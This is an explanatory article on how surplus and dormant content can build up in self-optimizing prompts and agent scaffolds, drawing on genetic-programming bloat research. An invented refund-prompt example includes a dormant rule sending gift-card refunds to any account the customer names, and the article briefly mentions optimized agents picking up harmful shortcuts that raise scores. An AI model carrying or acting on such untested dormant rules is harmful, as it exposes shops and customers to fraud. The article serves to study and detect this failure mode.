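# Hidden accumulation in self-optimizing prompts and agent scaffolds

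## What are self-optimizing prompts and scaffolds, and what could accumulate in them?

A self-optimizing prompt is a set of instructions for a language model that a program repeatedly rewrites, keeping the versions that score better on a set of test tasks. The same procedure works on a scaffold, the larger body of software that turns a language model into an agent that can act through tools as well as answer questions. Engineers use this procedure because the wording of the instructions and the design of the software strongly affect performance, and tuning both by hand for every new model is slow.

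Because the loop judges each version by its score, it may keep text and code that don't improve the score. Some of this surplus might later change the agent's behaviour in a situation the tests didn't cover. Researchers saw surplus code build up in the early 1990s in genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs. Their programs kept growing after they had stopped improving.

### Prompts and scaffolds

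A prompt is the text a language model receives before or with a task, including any standing instructions. A customer-service assistant's prompt might contain the shop's refund policy, a few sample replies and the customer's message. The model answers with text and then stops. On its own, the model has no memory between calls and cannot run a tool, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

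A scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, workflow and control code. If the model writes a request to look up order 1182, code in the scaffold performs the lookup, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and decides whether to call the model again. Many developers call this a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), also counts sandboxes, validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness. Because the terms overlap so much, "scaffold" can refer to all of these parts.

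Material could also accumulate in a coding agent's instruction file. This file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing rules that the agent reads when it works on a project.

### One round of optimization

A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly proposes new versions of a prompt, scores them on examples and keeps the better ones; GEPA is a well-known one. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, study the same process applied to a whole scaffold, where the optimizer may edit, add or delete almost any file. Details differ between systems, but a typical round runs like this:

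1. The program runs the current version on a set of example tasks.
2. A grader, which may be a piece of code or another language model, scores each attempt.
3. A language model receives the current version together with some of the failures and writes one or more revisions.
4. The program runs the revisions on examples and scores them too.
5. If a revision satisfies the acceptance rule, it becomes the current version. Otherwise the old version stays.

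The loop repeats until it runs out of budget or stops finding improvements. The chain of versions from the first to the latest is called the lineage.

Rules for accepting a revision vary. The loop in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) updates the prompt only if the best candidate beats the current one on a score that combines accuracy with stability under paraphrase. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a search that generates a pool of candidate scaffolds, then picks the one with the highest validation score. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the optimizer had 100 to 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between revisions, and ran for at most three rounds.

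A fuller example comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, who had models revise the very scaffolds they were running in. They divided the tasks into two groups and showed the model failures from only one of them. Let *a* be the change in the number of passed tasks in the group the model could learn from, and *b* the change in the hidden group. The loop accepted an edit only if

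a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and max(a, b) > 0.

Neither group may get worse, and at least one must get better. When several edits from one round passed, the loop merged them. One starting instruction told the agent to begin by finding the smallest relevant place to edit. For MiniMax M2.5, the loop replaced it with an instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible. With this and two other accepted edits, the model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

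The hidden group in this experiment helped decide which edits survived, so it was not an untouched test. Ursekar and colleagues keep a third set of tasks out of the search and use it for scoring only after the optimizer has selected its final candidate.

The rule also applies to an edit as a whole. If an edit contains four sentences and the pass count goes up, all four stay, even if only some of them helped. One extra pass is enough to keep an edit, and it can happen by chance because agents behave differently from run to run. Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluations to make such chance results less likely.

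*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own history or feedback, to perform better in future. The changes have to persist, so material from an early task can still be there many tasks later.

### Genetic programming and bloat

Genetic programming is a search method that evolves programs by varying them and selecting those with the best scores. It usually represents a program as a tree. The formula x + 3 × y looks like this:

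```
    +
   / \
  x   ×
     / \
    3   y
```

The search begins with a population of such trees, often random ones. It runs each tree on sample inputs and scores it by comparing its outputs with the correct ones. This score is the tree's fitness. The search then favours fitter trees as parents, commonly by drawing a few trees at random and picking the fittest.

New trees come from mutation and crossover. Mutation changes part of one parent at random. It might replace the 3 above with a 2, or swap a whole branch for a randomly generated one. Crossover builds a child from parts of two parents. If the other parent is (y − 1) × x, crossover might replace 3 × y with the branch y − 1, which gives x + (y − 1). Most children are no better than their parents, but the few that are better take over the population over many generations.

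Now suppose variation turns the original tree into (x + 3 × y) + (x − x). The tree has grown from five nodes to nine, but its output is the same for every input. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe bloat as continuous growth of the evolved programs without significant improvement in their quality. Growth alone is not bloat, because a population that starts from tiny programs may need bigger ones to solve the problem. Bloat makes programs slower to run and harder to interpret, and it can also slow the search. For example, Lissovoi and Oliveto describe a large block of code inside an "if" statement whose condition is always false. Mutations inside that block don't affect the program's output, so the search wastes its attempts there.

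Whether useless code accumulates depends a lot on whether the search accepts changes that leave the score the same. The simplest algorithm that Lissovoi and Oliveto analyse keeps one program, makes one mutated child per step, and accepts the child unless it is worse. The useless branch x − x can therefore enter the program without any gain. A stricter variant accepts only children that are better than the parent, so x − x can enter only alongside a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues' rule for scaffolds resembles the stricter variant. Several competing theories try to explain why programs grow, but it is far from clear that they apply to revisions by a language model, which are written with a purpose rather than made at random.

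### A refund assistant with six rules

An invented example shows the possible kinds of surplus. A shop uses a language model to handle refunds, and an optimizer has been revising the prompt for some weeks. The test suite has twenty conversations, all with customers who paid by credit card. The grader checks whether the assistant looked up the order and made the right refund decision, and ignores style. The prompt now has six rules, and with all six in place, the assistant passes every test.

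| Rule | Kind | Tests passed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund only purchases made in the last 30 days. | Useful | 14 |
| 2. Look up the order before promising a refund. | Useful, but rule 3 repeats it | 20 |
| 3. Never promise a refund on an order you have not looked up. | Redundant | 20 |
| 4. If an order total is below zero, ask a supervisor. | Inert | 20 |
| 5. In dates, write the month as a word. | Hitchhiker | 20 |
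| 6. If the customer paid by gift card, send the refund to any account they name. | Dormant | 20 |

Rule 1 is worth keeping. Rules 2 and 3 do the same job, so deleting one of them has no effect, but if both are deleted the assistant starts promising refunds on orders it has not checked. Removing one part and measuring what changes is called ablation. Ablating this prompt one line at a time makes Rules 2 and 3 both look useless, even though the prompt needs one of them.

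Rule 4 is inert content, meaning text or code whose removal would never change the system's behaviour. The shop's database rejects negative totals, so the situation the rule describes cannot arise. In genetic programming, such code is called an intron.

The proposing model wrote rules 1 and 5 in the same revision after looking at failures over purchase dates. The revision was accepted because rule 1's 30-day limit fixed those failures. Rule 5 is therefore a hitchhiker, meaning content kept because it was inherited together with something useful. It affects the assistant's replies, but in a way that the grader does not score.

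Rule 6 is dormant content, meaning it has no effect on the cases tested but would affect the output under some untested condition. It will activate the first time a customer pays by gift card, and a thief with a stolen gift card could then have the money sent to an account of their choice.

The test suite gives the same result for rules 4, 5 and 6. To tell them apart, we need a fact about the database for rule 4, the revision history for rule 5 and, for rule 6, a test conversation that involves a gift card. The labels can also overlap, since "hitchhiker" describes how a line got in and "dormant" describes what it does. Rule 6 may well have arrived as a hitchhiker too.

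Better tests would expose rule 6, but only if somebody thinks to include the missing case. Anthropic advises developers to test both situations where a behaviour should occur and situations where it should not, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization".

Real scaffolds contain lines that are just as hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues' loop kept an edit for MiniMax M2.5 that tells the agent to label image references "image_url" instead of "image", although the researchers had excluded tasks that require image input. They connect the edit to failures with badly formatted tool content, so it may have been useful, but we can't tell from the pass count.

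### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The worry about hidden accumulation combines three claims: that content accumulates, that it is inert, and that it later becomes active and does harm. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

To establish accumulation, a researcher needs the prompt's lineage, meaning its successive versions. Either the versions must grow while their scores on fresh tasks stay roughly level, or a much shorter version of the final prompt must do equally well. A long prompt is weak evidence by itself, because the task may require one.

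Testing whether lines in a prompt are inert requires ablation, which means removing them singly and in groups, with enough repeated runs to separate an effect from chance. Results can vary considerably by chance. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. Even careful ablation covers only the tested conditions, but an inert line must have no effect under any condition. A programmer can sometimes prove this for a branch of code, but running more examples can't establish it for a sentence in a prompt.

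Establishing harmful activation requires more evidence. Researchers have to identify the content and the condition that activates it, show that under that condition the agent behaves differently with the content than without it, and show that the difference causes harm. The content's history also matters, because an agent that becomes less safe after optimization may have picked up a harmful shortcut that raised its score. That is a serious problem, but a different one, because the content was active and rewarded from the start.

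A strictly inert line has no effect under any condition, so it can never become active and do harm. The safety concern is dormant content that testers have mistaken for inert content. A prompt could be full of useless lines without containing a dangerous one.

### Unreached code and loaded text

Scaffolds contain both code and text. *AutoSaddler* (2026), a system for optimizing scaffolds, distinguishes "capability patches", which change executable code or workflow logic, from "steering patches", which change only wording, such as prompts and tool descriptions. Surplus code and surplus text behave differently, because code behind a condition that is never met does not run, while the model processes every line of a loaded prompt each time, whether or not the line applies to the current case.

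That processing has measurable effects. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the model's raw score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1. If other words' scores stay the same, that drop cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any of them to about a third. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3. "Berlin" can remain the most likely answer after such a drop, and the researchers tested fairly small models, but they also found that irrelevant text reduced accuracy on four practical tasks.

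Irrelevant text can help, too. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran an optimization loop that rejected any prompt with vocabulary related to the task. The loop generated 24 candidates, kept the best five, had a model rewrite them into 24 new ones, and did this for three rounds. On the largest model they tried, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks. A standard instruction to reason step by step averaged 59.8%, and prompts from an optimizer that was allowed to address the task averaged 68.0%. On the smallest model, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the step-by-step instruction. A reader therefore cannot assume that a line has no effect because its subject is unrelated to the task. How often an arbitrary leftover line matters is still unknown from this experiment, because the loop selected these prompts for their effect on scores.

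Treating rule 4 in the refund prompt as inert is therefore an idealization. As code, the rule would never run because its condition is never true, but as prompt text it might slightly shift how the assistant treats ordinary orders. In practice, calling prompt text "inert" can mean only that nobody has measured an effect.

Some text goes unread for long stretches, and it has no influence on the model until the scaffold loads it. Agents load skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of job, only when they need them. One edit that Zhang and colleagues' loop kept for the model Qwen3.5 adds a warning about missing files only after a tool call has failed.

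## Why do programs grow under genetic programming?

Useless code doesn't lower a program's score if the score measures only output. This explains why useless code can survive, but not why programs keep getting longer, because crossover could delete useless branches as often as it adds them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed at least six explanations for this growth, all of which must be consistent with the same arithmetic for how selection changes the average program size in a population.

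### The size-evolution equation

Suppose two parents have 10 and 40 nodes, and crossover makes two children by swapping a branch of 3 nodes in the first with a branch of 12 in the second. The children have 19 and 31 nodes, so the total is still 50. Many systems keep only one of the two children. If both parents are equally likely to supply that child's root, the child's expected size is still 25, the parents' average. Such crossover is called symmetric.

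With symmetric crossover and no mutation, then, the expected average size can change only through the choice of parents. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) states this result as a theorem, the size-evolution equation, and notes that Poli and McPhee simplified it in 2008. Let *s* be the size of a program and *p* the probability that selection picks it when drawing a parent. Then

expected mean size in the next generation = sum of *s* × *p* over all programs.

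Now suppose the search picks parents in proportion to their fitness, so that a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent. Subtracting the current mean size from both sides gives

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness.

The covariance is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter, and negative when they tend to be less fit. Here is the calculation for a population of four programs:

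| Size | Fitness | Size × fitness | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/8 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 2/8 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 2/8 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 3/8 |
| Mean: 25 | Mean: 2 | Mean: 57.5 | |

The covariance is 57.5 − 25 × 2 = 7.5. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives an expected growth of 3.75 nodes. The probabilities in the last column give the same answer: 10 × 1/8 + 20 × 2/8 + 30 × 2/8 + 40 × 3/8 = 28.75, which is 3.75 more than 25. If we reverse the fitness values, so that the smallest program is best, the expected change is −3.75. If all four programs are equally fit, the expected change is zero, although the actual average will still drift by chance.

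Many systems choose parents by tournament instead, taking the fittest of a few randomly drawn programs. The covariance formula no longer applies directly, but the sum of *s* × *p* still does. Larger tournaments select more strongly and so produce faster growth. The expected mean size of the same population rises from 25 to 30.6 with tournaments of two, and to 37.3 with tournaments of six.

The equation shows that programs grow when larger ones leave more offspring, but not why they do. A theory of bloat has to explain why larger programs still leave more offspring once extra size no longer improves the answers.

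### Growth with and without selection

If selection is necessary for growth, programs should stop growing when the search ignores fitness. Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, compared six ways of breeding programs. He chose parents by tournaments of six, by a greedier tournament method that replaced losing programs one at a time, or at random. He tested each method with ordinary crossover and with "brood recombination", in which two parents produce ten children and only the best two survive. Brood recombination therefore applies some selection even when parents are chosen at random. He ran each combination twenty times on artificial problems that awarded points for particular patterns in the program's text.

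Average program size grew in proportion to the strength of selection. Only the combination of random parents and ordinary crossover, in which fitness plays no part, produced no growth. This result rests on the first two or three generations, because after that the cap on tree depth and the fixed size of the perfect solution limited growth.

In an earlier chapter of the same thesis, however, Tackett writes that programs grew faster in the runs with random selection than in the others. The two statements can't both be right, and later experiments support the finding that growth needs selection. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) ran genetic programming with and without selection on programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, and concluded that selection causes the growth. In *Bloat is Unnatural*, Stringer and Wu (2004) used a variable-length genetic algorithm,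 a relative of genetic programming. The average length of their candidates shrank without selection, and also when selection favoured a property unrelated to length.

These results count against Lee Altenberg's conjecture that bloat might come from an asymmetry in crossover itself, which would make programs grow even if no one scored them.

### Hitchhiking

Tackett suggested that programs grow because useless code is inherited along with useful code. An expression S that raises a program's score can sit inside many larger expressions that return the same value, such as S + (x − x). When crossover passes S on intact, it will probably pass on some of the surrounding code too. Programs that contain S have more offspring, so the surrounding code spreads, like the rule about dates in the refund prompt.

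Tackett recorded every expression that appeared in a population of 250 programs to see how common hitchhiking was, and called it "rampant". The target was a small tree made of two rewarded parts, and programs earned partial credit for containing pieces of it. He ranked the expressions by the highest average score that the programs containing them ever reached. Only two of the top nine had any value, and the top-ranked expression, the number 3.360636, earned no credit.

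The timing of the scores helped to distinguish useful expressions from hitchhikers. One useful expression was linked to a high score as soon as it appeared, whereas the useless ones reached the same level some generations later, as they became part of good programs. In another run, the search found the perfect solution, which had to match the target exactly and so could contain nothing extra. The hitchhikers in that run disappeared between generations 16 and 18.

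This is good evidence that useless code can spread along with useful code, but weaker evidence that this makes programs longer. Tackett's ranking used peak scores, and most of the hitchhikers seem to have peaked when they were almost extinct, surviving in only a few programs. Also, copying a program with its surplus code doesn't make it longer. Programs grow only if the surviving children gain more surplus than they lose, and hitchhiking alone doesn't explain why they would. Tackett wrote only that bloat "may be tied to" hitchhiking.

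### Defence against crossover

Another group of researchers argued that useless code protects a program's children from damage by crossover. If a program has 100 nodes and all of them are necessary, crossover always changes something that matters, and the child is usually worse. If the program also has 900 useless nodes, only one crossover in ten hits the necessary part. The longer program scores no higher than the shorter one, but more of its children work. In general, if *e* of a program's *n* nodes are necessary, the chance of hitting one is *e*/*n*, which falls with each useless node added.

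Langdon traces this idea to Andrew Singleton, and several groups developed it in the mid-1990s. In McPhee and Miller's version, the replication accuracy theory, a program that succeeds over many generations needs children that perform as well as it does.

Protection of this kind should depend on how variation works. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tested this with programs written as lists of instructions. Extra code improved fitness when a program could mutate only once, but gave no advantage when each instruction had its own chance of mutating. In the second case, if 20 instructions matter and each has a 1% chance of mutating, the chance that all 20 stay unchanged is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, whether the program has 20 instructions or 2,000. Extra code protects a program only if it makes mutations less likely to hit the code that matters. The study also found that useless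 code disappeared in simulations where running it used up scarce computing time, so the benefit of protection also has to outweigh the computing time it uses.

Tackett thought his results contradicted the defence theory. Brood recombination throws away damaged children, so programs should need less protection and grow more slowly, but they grew faster. However, brood recombination also makes selection stronger, and Tackett's data show that stronger selection speeds up growth. His experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell from it how much protection contributed.

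Soule tested the defence theory in his doctoral dissertation, using three problems from very different fields. He concluded that protection is definitely a cause of growth but cannot account for all of it.

### Removal bias and modification depth

Soule proposed a further cause to explain the remaining growth, and Soule and Foster (1998) presented it as a separate theory in *Removal Bias*. The theory starts from the position of inactive code, which, according to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), tends to lie low in the tree, in branches of below-average size.

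Crossover removes a branch from one program and replaces it with a branch from another. For the program to keep working, the removed branch should lie entirely within inactive code, and such branches are small. The inserted branch can be any size, because code in an inactive region has no effect. Suppose harmless removals average 3 nodes and inserted branches average 8. The children that still work will then be, on average, 5 nodes larger than the parents whose branches were replaced.

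This is consistent with the size-evolution equation. Crossover conserves nodes, so for every child that gains 5 nodes, another loses 5. But the smaller child is more likely to have lost something important. Selection then discards it in the next round, which raises the average program size. Soule confirmed that removal bias occurs and found that it causes enough growth to account for the growth that protection didn't explain.

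Both theories rely on inactive code. *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) rejected that assumption. *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) proposed an alternative in which programs can grow without any useless code. A change far from the root usually does less harm than a change near it. In a large formula, altering a number at the end of a long branch may barely affect the result, while replacing the operation at the root can change it completely.

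The depth of a change is also related to size. Large trees have deeper points, so a deep change usually means a large parent. Deep points have little underneath them, so a deep change usually removes a small branch. Children that survive crossover therefore tend to come from large parents and to have lost little, and both tendencies make them bigger.

Luke reports evidence that "directly contradicts intron theories" of growth in tree-based genetic programming. If he is right, tree growth causes useless code to build up, rather than the reverse. His explanation still has a lot in common with removal bias. In both, crossovers that remove small branches are the safest, but the two differ on whether this is because the branches are inactive, as in removal bias, or because they are deep, as in Luke's explanation. Luke's theory also doesn't apply to programs written as lists of instructions, where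 no instruction is deeper than another.

### Longer programs outnumber short ones

Langdon and Poli explain growth by the number of programs available to the search. With six inputs and four functions that each combine two values, there are 144 possible trees with three nodes, 6,912 with five and 414,720 with seven. Most give wrong answers. But in tutorial slides from 2004, Langdon reports that above a certain length, the proportion of programs with a particular behaviour no longer depends on length, so the number of programs with that behaviour must rise as steeply as the total.

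Early in a run, selection favours programs that give better answers. Later, improvements become rare, and most new programs that survive only perform as well as the old ones. Far more long programs than short ones perform equally well, so a search that samples them at random will mostly find long ones, and average length rises. The argument depends on selection because it discards programs that have lost the right behaviour, including many of the short ones.

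This explanation doesn't depend on crossover, so it predicts growth under any kind of random variation. Experiments with the simulated ant support this, since programs also grew when mutation replaced crossover. The explanation is less convincing about how quickly programs grow. It treats the search as if it sampled from all programs with the right behaviour, but crossover and mutation produce variants of the current programs. The rate of growth depends on which variants these operators tend to produce, and we can't work that out by counting the possible programs.

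### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli began with the fact that symmetric crossover changes the spread of program sizes but not the expected mean. After many rounds, the population contains many short programs and a few very long ones. For example, four programs of 25 nodes each might become programs of 5, 10, 15 and 70 nodes, and the mean would still be 25.

If no program with fewer than 12 nodes can do reasonably well on the problem, selection leaves the programs of 5 and 10 nodes without offspring. The remaining two average 42.5 nodes. Another round of crossover creates more short programs, selection removes those too, and the average climbs again.

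This model requires a minimum size for fairly good programs, as *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) explains, and does not involve useless code. The study also reports that experiments supported the model, and that bloat is worse if crossover has had time to spread out program sizes before selection begins. In the size-evolution equation, the covariance between size and fitness stays positive because crossover keeps producing short, unfit programs.

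Crossover bias can't explain why programs grow in runs that use only mutation. It should also weaken once nearly every program is well above the minimum size, which happens only in very long runs.

### A hundred thousand generations

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran genetic programming for far longer than anyone had before. The programs had to reproduce a six-input multiplexer, a logic circuit that uses two inputs to select which of the other four to copy to the output. Langdon used a population of 500 program trees, selected parents through tournaments of seven, and produced offspring by crossover without mutation. Each run ended after 10,000 generations, or sooner if a tree reached a million nodes. The tests covered all 64 possible inputs, so code that didn't change a tree's output in the tests wouldn't change it for any input.

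In the first run, every tree had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing until the run hit the million-node limit after 5,355 generations. On average, only 497 instructions per tree affected the output. One perfect tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes. When the trees were overlaid, their useful parts together covered just 721 positions around the root.

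Selection could still drive growth when almost every tree had a perfect score, because crossover broke a few children, though never more than 11 out of 500 in one generation. A third of the later generations had no broken trees. Each broken tree took part in about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that chose the next parents, and lost. Broken trees tended to be small, so removing them slightly raised the average size. Over thousands of generations, this was enough to keep the trees growing.

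Langdon examined 6,695 of these broken children whose parents both had perfect scores. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied the root, 30% were larger, and 19% were the same size. Harmful crossovers tended to remove more than they added, as both removal bias and Luke's theory predict. But parent size mattered much more, since 90% of the parents that supplied the roots were smaller than average.

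These small parents had perfect scores, so they could solve the problem. Their weakness was that crossover was more likely to hit something important in them. This is the clearest evidence for the defence theory at this late stage of evolution. It fits crossover bias less well, because under that theory short programs lose because they are too small to solve the problem.

The protection came from a broader class of code than the defence theory usually describes. Langdon calls a branch an intron only if it could not affect the output even after crossover had changed it, and there weren't enough introns to explain why so few children broke. Most of the protection came from branches that returned the same value, such as 1, for every input. The code beneath such a constant has no effect on the output, although changing it could in principle give it one.

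Changes below these constants very rarely lowered fitness. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, crossover changed only code below a constant in 99.6% of children. Of these nearly 500 children per generation, about 1.9 lost fitness on average. Crossover changed code elsewhere in only about two children per generation, of which 0.8 lost fitness on average. Changes elsewhere were therefore about a hundred times as likely to lower fitness.

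The same mechanism suggests where growth should slow down. A population of *N* trees undergoes *N* crossovers per generation. If a tree has *n* nodes and a useful core of *c*, each crossover hits the core with probability *c*/*n*, so the expected number of hits per generation is *N* × *c*/*n*. Once trees are so large that this number falls well below one, most generations contain no broken children and selection has nothing to act on. Langdon therefore placed the limit near

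tree size ≈ population size × core size.

For his main runs, this comes to 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes. Above that size, he expected the average tree size to rise and fall at random. If it fell far enough, the trees would become fragile again, selection would resume, and the trees would start growing again.

To test the limit, he made ten further runs of up to 100,000 generations with no cap on size and a population of only 50 trees, which should have put the limit at about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. But the trees shrank again, and by the end of each run the average tree was between 0.01% and 6% of the size of that run's largest. The median of the average sizes, across all runs and generations, was 42,507 nodes.

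That is the right order of magnitude, although sizes fluctuate widely around the "limit" rather than staying below it. The test is also inexact, because only two of the ten runs solved the problem and Langdon didn't know how large the useful cores were in these runs, so he used the figure from the larger populations.

He also compared the distribution of tree sizes in the main runs with the one theory predicts for crossover without selection. The match was good but not exact, with some sizes more common than predicted. Because the prediction assumes that fitness has no influence, the mismatch may only mean that a little selection remained. It doesn't refute the idea that crossover creates many short programs.

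### Which explanations hold up

*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) divides the theories according to whether they depend on introns. They also differ in whether they need crossover, or would work with any random change to a program:

| Explanation | Needs useless code? | Needs crossover? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | Yes | Yes |
| Defence against crossover | Yes | No, mutation can do damage too |
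| Removal bias | Yes | No, replacing branches is enough |
| Modification-point depth | No | No |
| More long programs than short | No | No |
| Crossover bias | No | Yes |

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they describe different reasons why larger programs leave more offspring. Soule found both protection and removal bias in the same experiments. The explanations may also matter at different times. Crossover bias is most plausible early on, when many programs are still too short to do well, and protection is best supported after the whole population has reached the same score.

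Two stronger claims conflict with the evidence. Altenberg's conjecture that programs would grow without selection conflicts with experiments by Langdon and Poli and by Stringer and Wu. It also conflicts with the size-evolution equation wherever crossover is symmetric. The claim that protection explains all growth conflicts with Soule's and Luke's measurements. Hitchhiking hasn't been refuted, but it is a better explanation of how useless code spreads than of why programs lengthen.

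Researchers still disagree about whether useless code causes programs to grow or results from their growth. Luke's work suggests that it results from growth, while Langdon's long runs suggest that it causes growth, at least in populations that have stopped improving. Langdon's evidence comes from one small logic problem, with crossover as the only source of variation. An experiment that measured how much each mechanism contributes to growth from the first generation to the last, on several kinds of problem, could settle much of the disagreement.

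## Does inert code in genetic programming ever become active?

Unused code in an evolved program can start to have an effect, and in some systems this happens routinely. A strictly inert branch never affects the program that contains it, but crossover can copy it into another program where it does have an effect, and mutation can connect it to the output. The search scores each new program immediately, so a program with damage that shows up in the tests usually produces no offspring.

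New inputs are a more worrying route, because they can activate dormant code after the search has ended, when nobody is scoring the results.

### Crossover and spare fragments

In the program x + 0 × (y × y), the branch y × y has no effect because the program multiplies it by zero. If crossover copies that branch over the 3 in another program, x + 3, the result is x + y × y, and the branch now affects the output. Crossover could also activate the branch in place by replacing the zero in the original program with a 2.

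In Langdon's multiplexer runs, when crossover replaced only code that had no effect, about one child in 260 scored worse, and selection then worked against it.

Spare fragments might also help the search. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025), in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, write that researchers believe introns are useful as extra material for variation. John Koza, who popularised genetic programming, observed that pruning introns in every generation significantly lowers performance, as cited by Ratle and Sebag in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, simplifying programs during a run can also make the search settle too early on a poor solution. We can't tell from these findings why the introns helped,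 because pruning removes both the spare fragments and the protection against crossover.

Ratle and Sebag doubted that a search needs introns. Their method has no crossover. It stores probabilities for building formulas, generates each population from scratch, and raises the probabilities of the choices that the best formulas made. They reasoned that if introns are valuable in themselves, this method should either produce them or perform badly. The task was to rediscover a physical law for how a material stretches under a constant force. After two million evaluations per run, their method had found the law in 5 of 20 runs and standard genetic programming in none, while the size of their method's formulas stayed almost constant. The comparison shows that a search can succeed without accumulating introns, but it can't show that introns are useless, because the two methods differ in much more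 than their introns.

### New inputs

Suppose a program contains the rule "if the temperature is above 60, return 0", and every training case has a temperature between 10 and 40. Removing the rule would not change the training results, but the rule will decide the answer in any later case above 60 degrees.

Wolfgang Banzhaf and Illya Bakurov came close to measuring how common this is in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*. They evolved formulas on five real datasets, using 70% of each for training. For every tree, they recorded what each branch returned on the training cases. If a large branch and a small one returned the same values to five decimal places, they replaced the large one with the small one. For example, y + y + y could be replaced with 3 × y. The remaining working part was, on average, two to three times smaller than the full tree.

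This procedure used only training cases, so it would also have removed any branch that did nothing in training but affected the output on other data. Removing such branches would have made the shortened trees give different answers on the other 30% of the data. But the errors of the full and shortened trees overlapped on both training and test data. The two versions disagreed in about 1% of cases, mostly on one dataset, which Banzhaf and Bakurov attribute to rounding.

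Dormant code was therefore rare or unimportant in these formulas. But the formulas used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they couldn't contain a rule like the one about temperature. The test cases also came from the same datasets as the training cases, and the published curves show medians, which can hide a few large failures.

Division can make a negligible term large on new inputs, even without an "if". For example, a formula might include the term 0.001 / (x − 7) and be trained on x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The term never changes the answer by more than 0.0005 on these cases, so it looks negligible. At x = 7.0001 it adds 10, and at x = 7 it is undefined. Many systems use "protected" division, which returns a fixed value when the divisor is zero, but that doesn't help at 7.0001.

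The survey describes a stricter remedy called interval arithmetic, which computes the range of values that each part of a formula can take. If x ranges from 0 to 10, then x − 7 ranges from −7 to 3. That range includes zero, so the search can reject a formula that divides by x − 7 without testing it at x = 7. Such failures are a recognised weakness of evolved formulas, but they don't depend on bloat, since a very short formula can contain the same division.

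### Unused nodes in Cartesian genetic programming

Unused code becoming active is easiest to see in Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller developed in the late 1990s from work on evolving circuits. A program is a fixed-length list of numbered nodes. Each node applies a function to the program's inputs or to the results of earlier nodes. A few extra numbers specify which nodes supply the outputs. A node is active if its result reaches an output, directly or through other nodes.

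Miller (2014) gives an example in *Cartesian Genetic Programming* with two inputs, numbered 0 and 1, which we call x and y. Each node has three numbers. The first selects the function (0 for addition, 1 for subtraction, 2 for multiplication), and the other two show where its values come from.

| Node | Numbers | Result | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 0 1 | x + y | First output |
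| 3 | 1 0 0 | x − x = 0 | Fourth output, node 4 |
| 4 | 1 3 1 | 0 − y = −y | Nodes 6 and 7 |
| 5 | 2 0 1 | x × y | Second output, node 7 |
| 6 | 0 4 4 | −2y | Nowhere |
| 7 | 2 5 4 | −x × y² | Third output |

Node 6 is inactive. If a mutation switches its function from addition to multiplication, its result changes from −2y to y², but all four outputs stay the same. A later mutation might redirect the third output from node 7 to node 6. That output would then be y², but without the first mutation it would have been −2y.

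The usual search keeps one parent, makes four mutated children, and replaces the parent if a child scores at least as well. Because a tie is enough, changes to inactive nodes can build up without selection favouring or opposing them, a process called neutral drift.

Most nodes are inactive even in a random program. For the simplest case, in which each node takes one value and the last node supplies the output, Miller calculates that a program of nine nodes has 2.83 active ones on average. For *n* nodes the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows so slowly that a program with 100 nodes would have only about five active ones.

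### Does neutral drift help the search?

Miller and Smith (2006) argue in *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming* that this unused "junk" is very beneficial. Miller reports that the search worked best when 95% of the genes were inactive, for a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. The working programs stayed small even when the lists were long, so there was plenty of unused code but no bloat.

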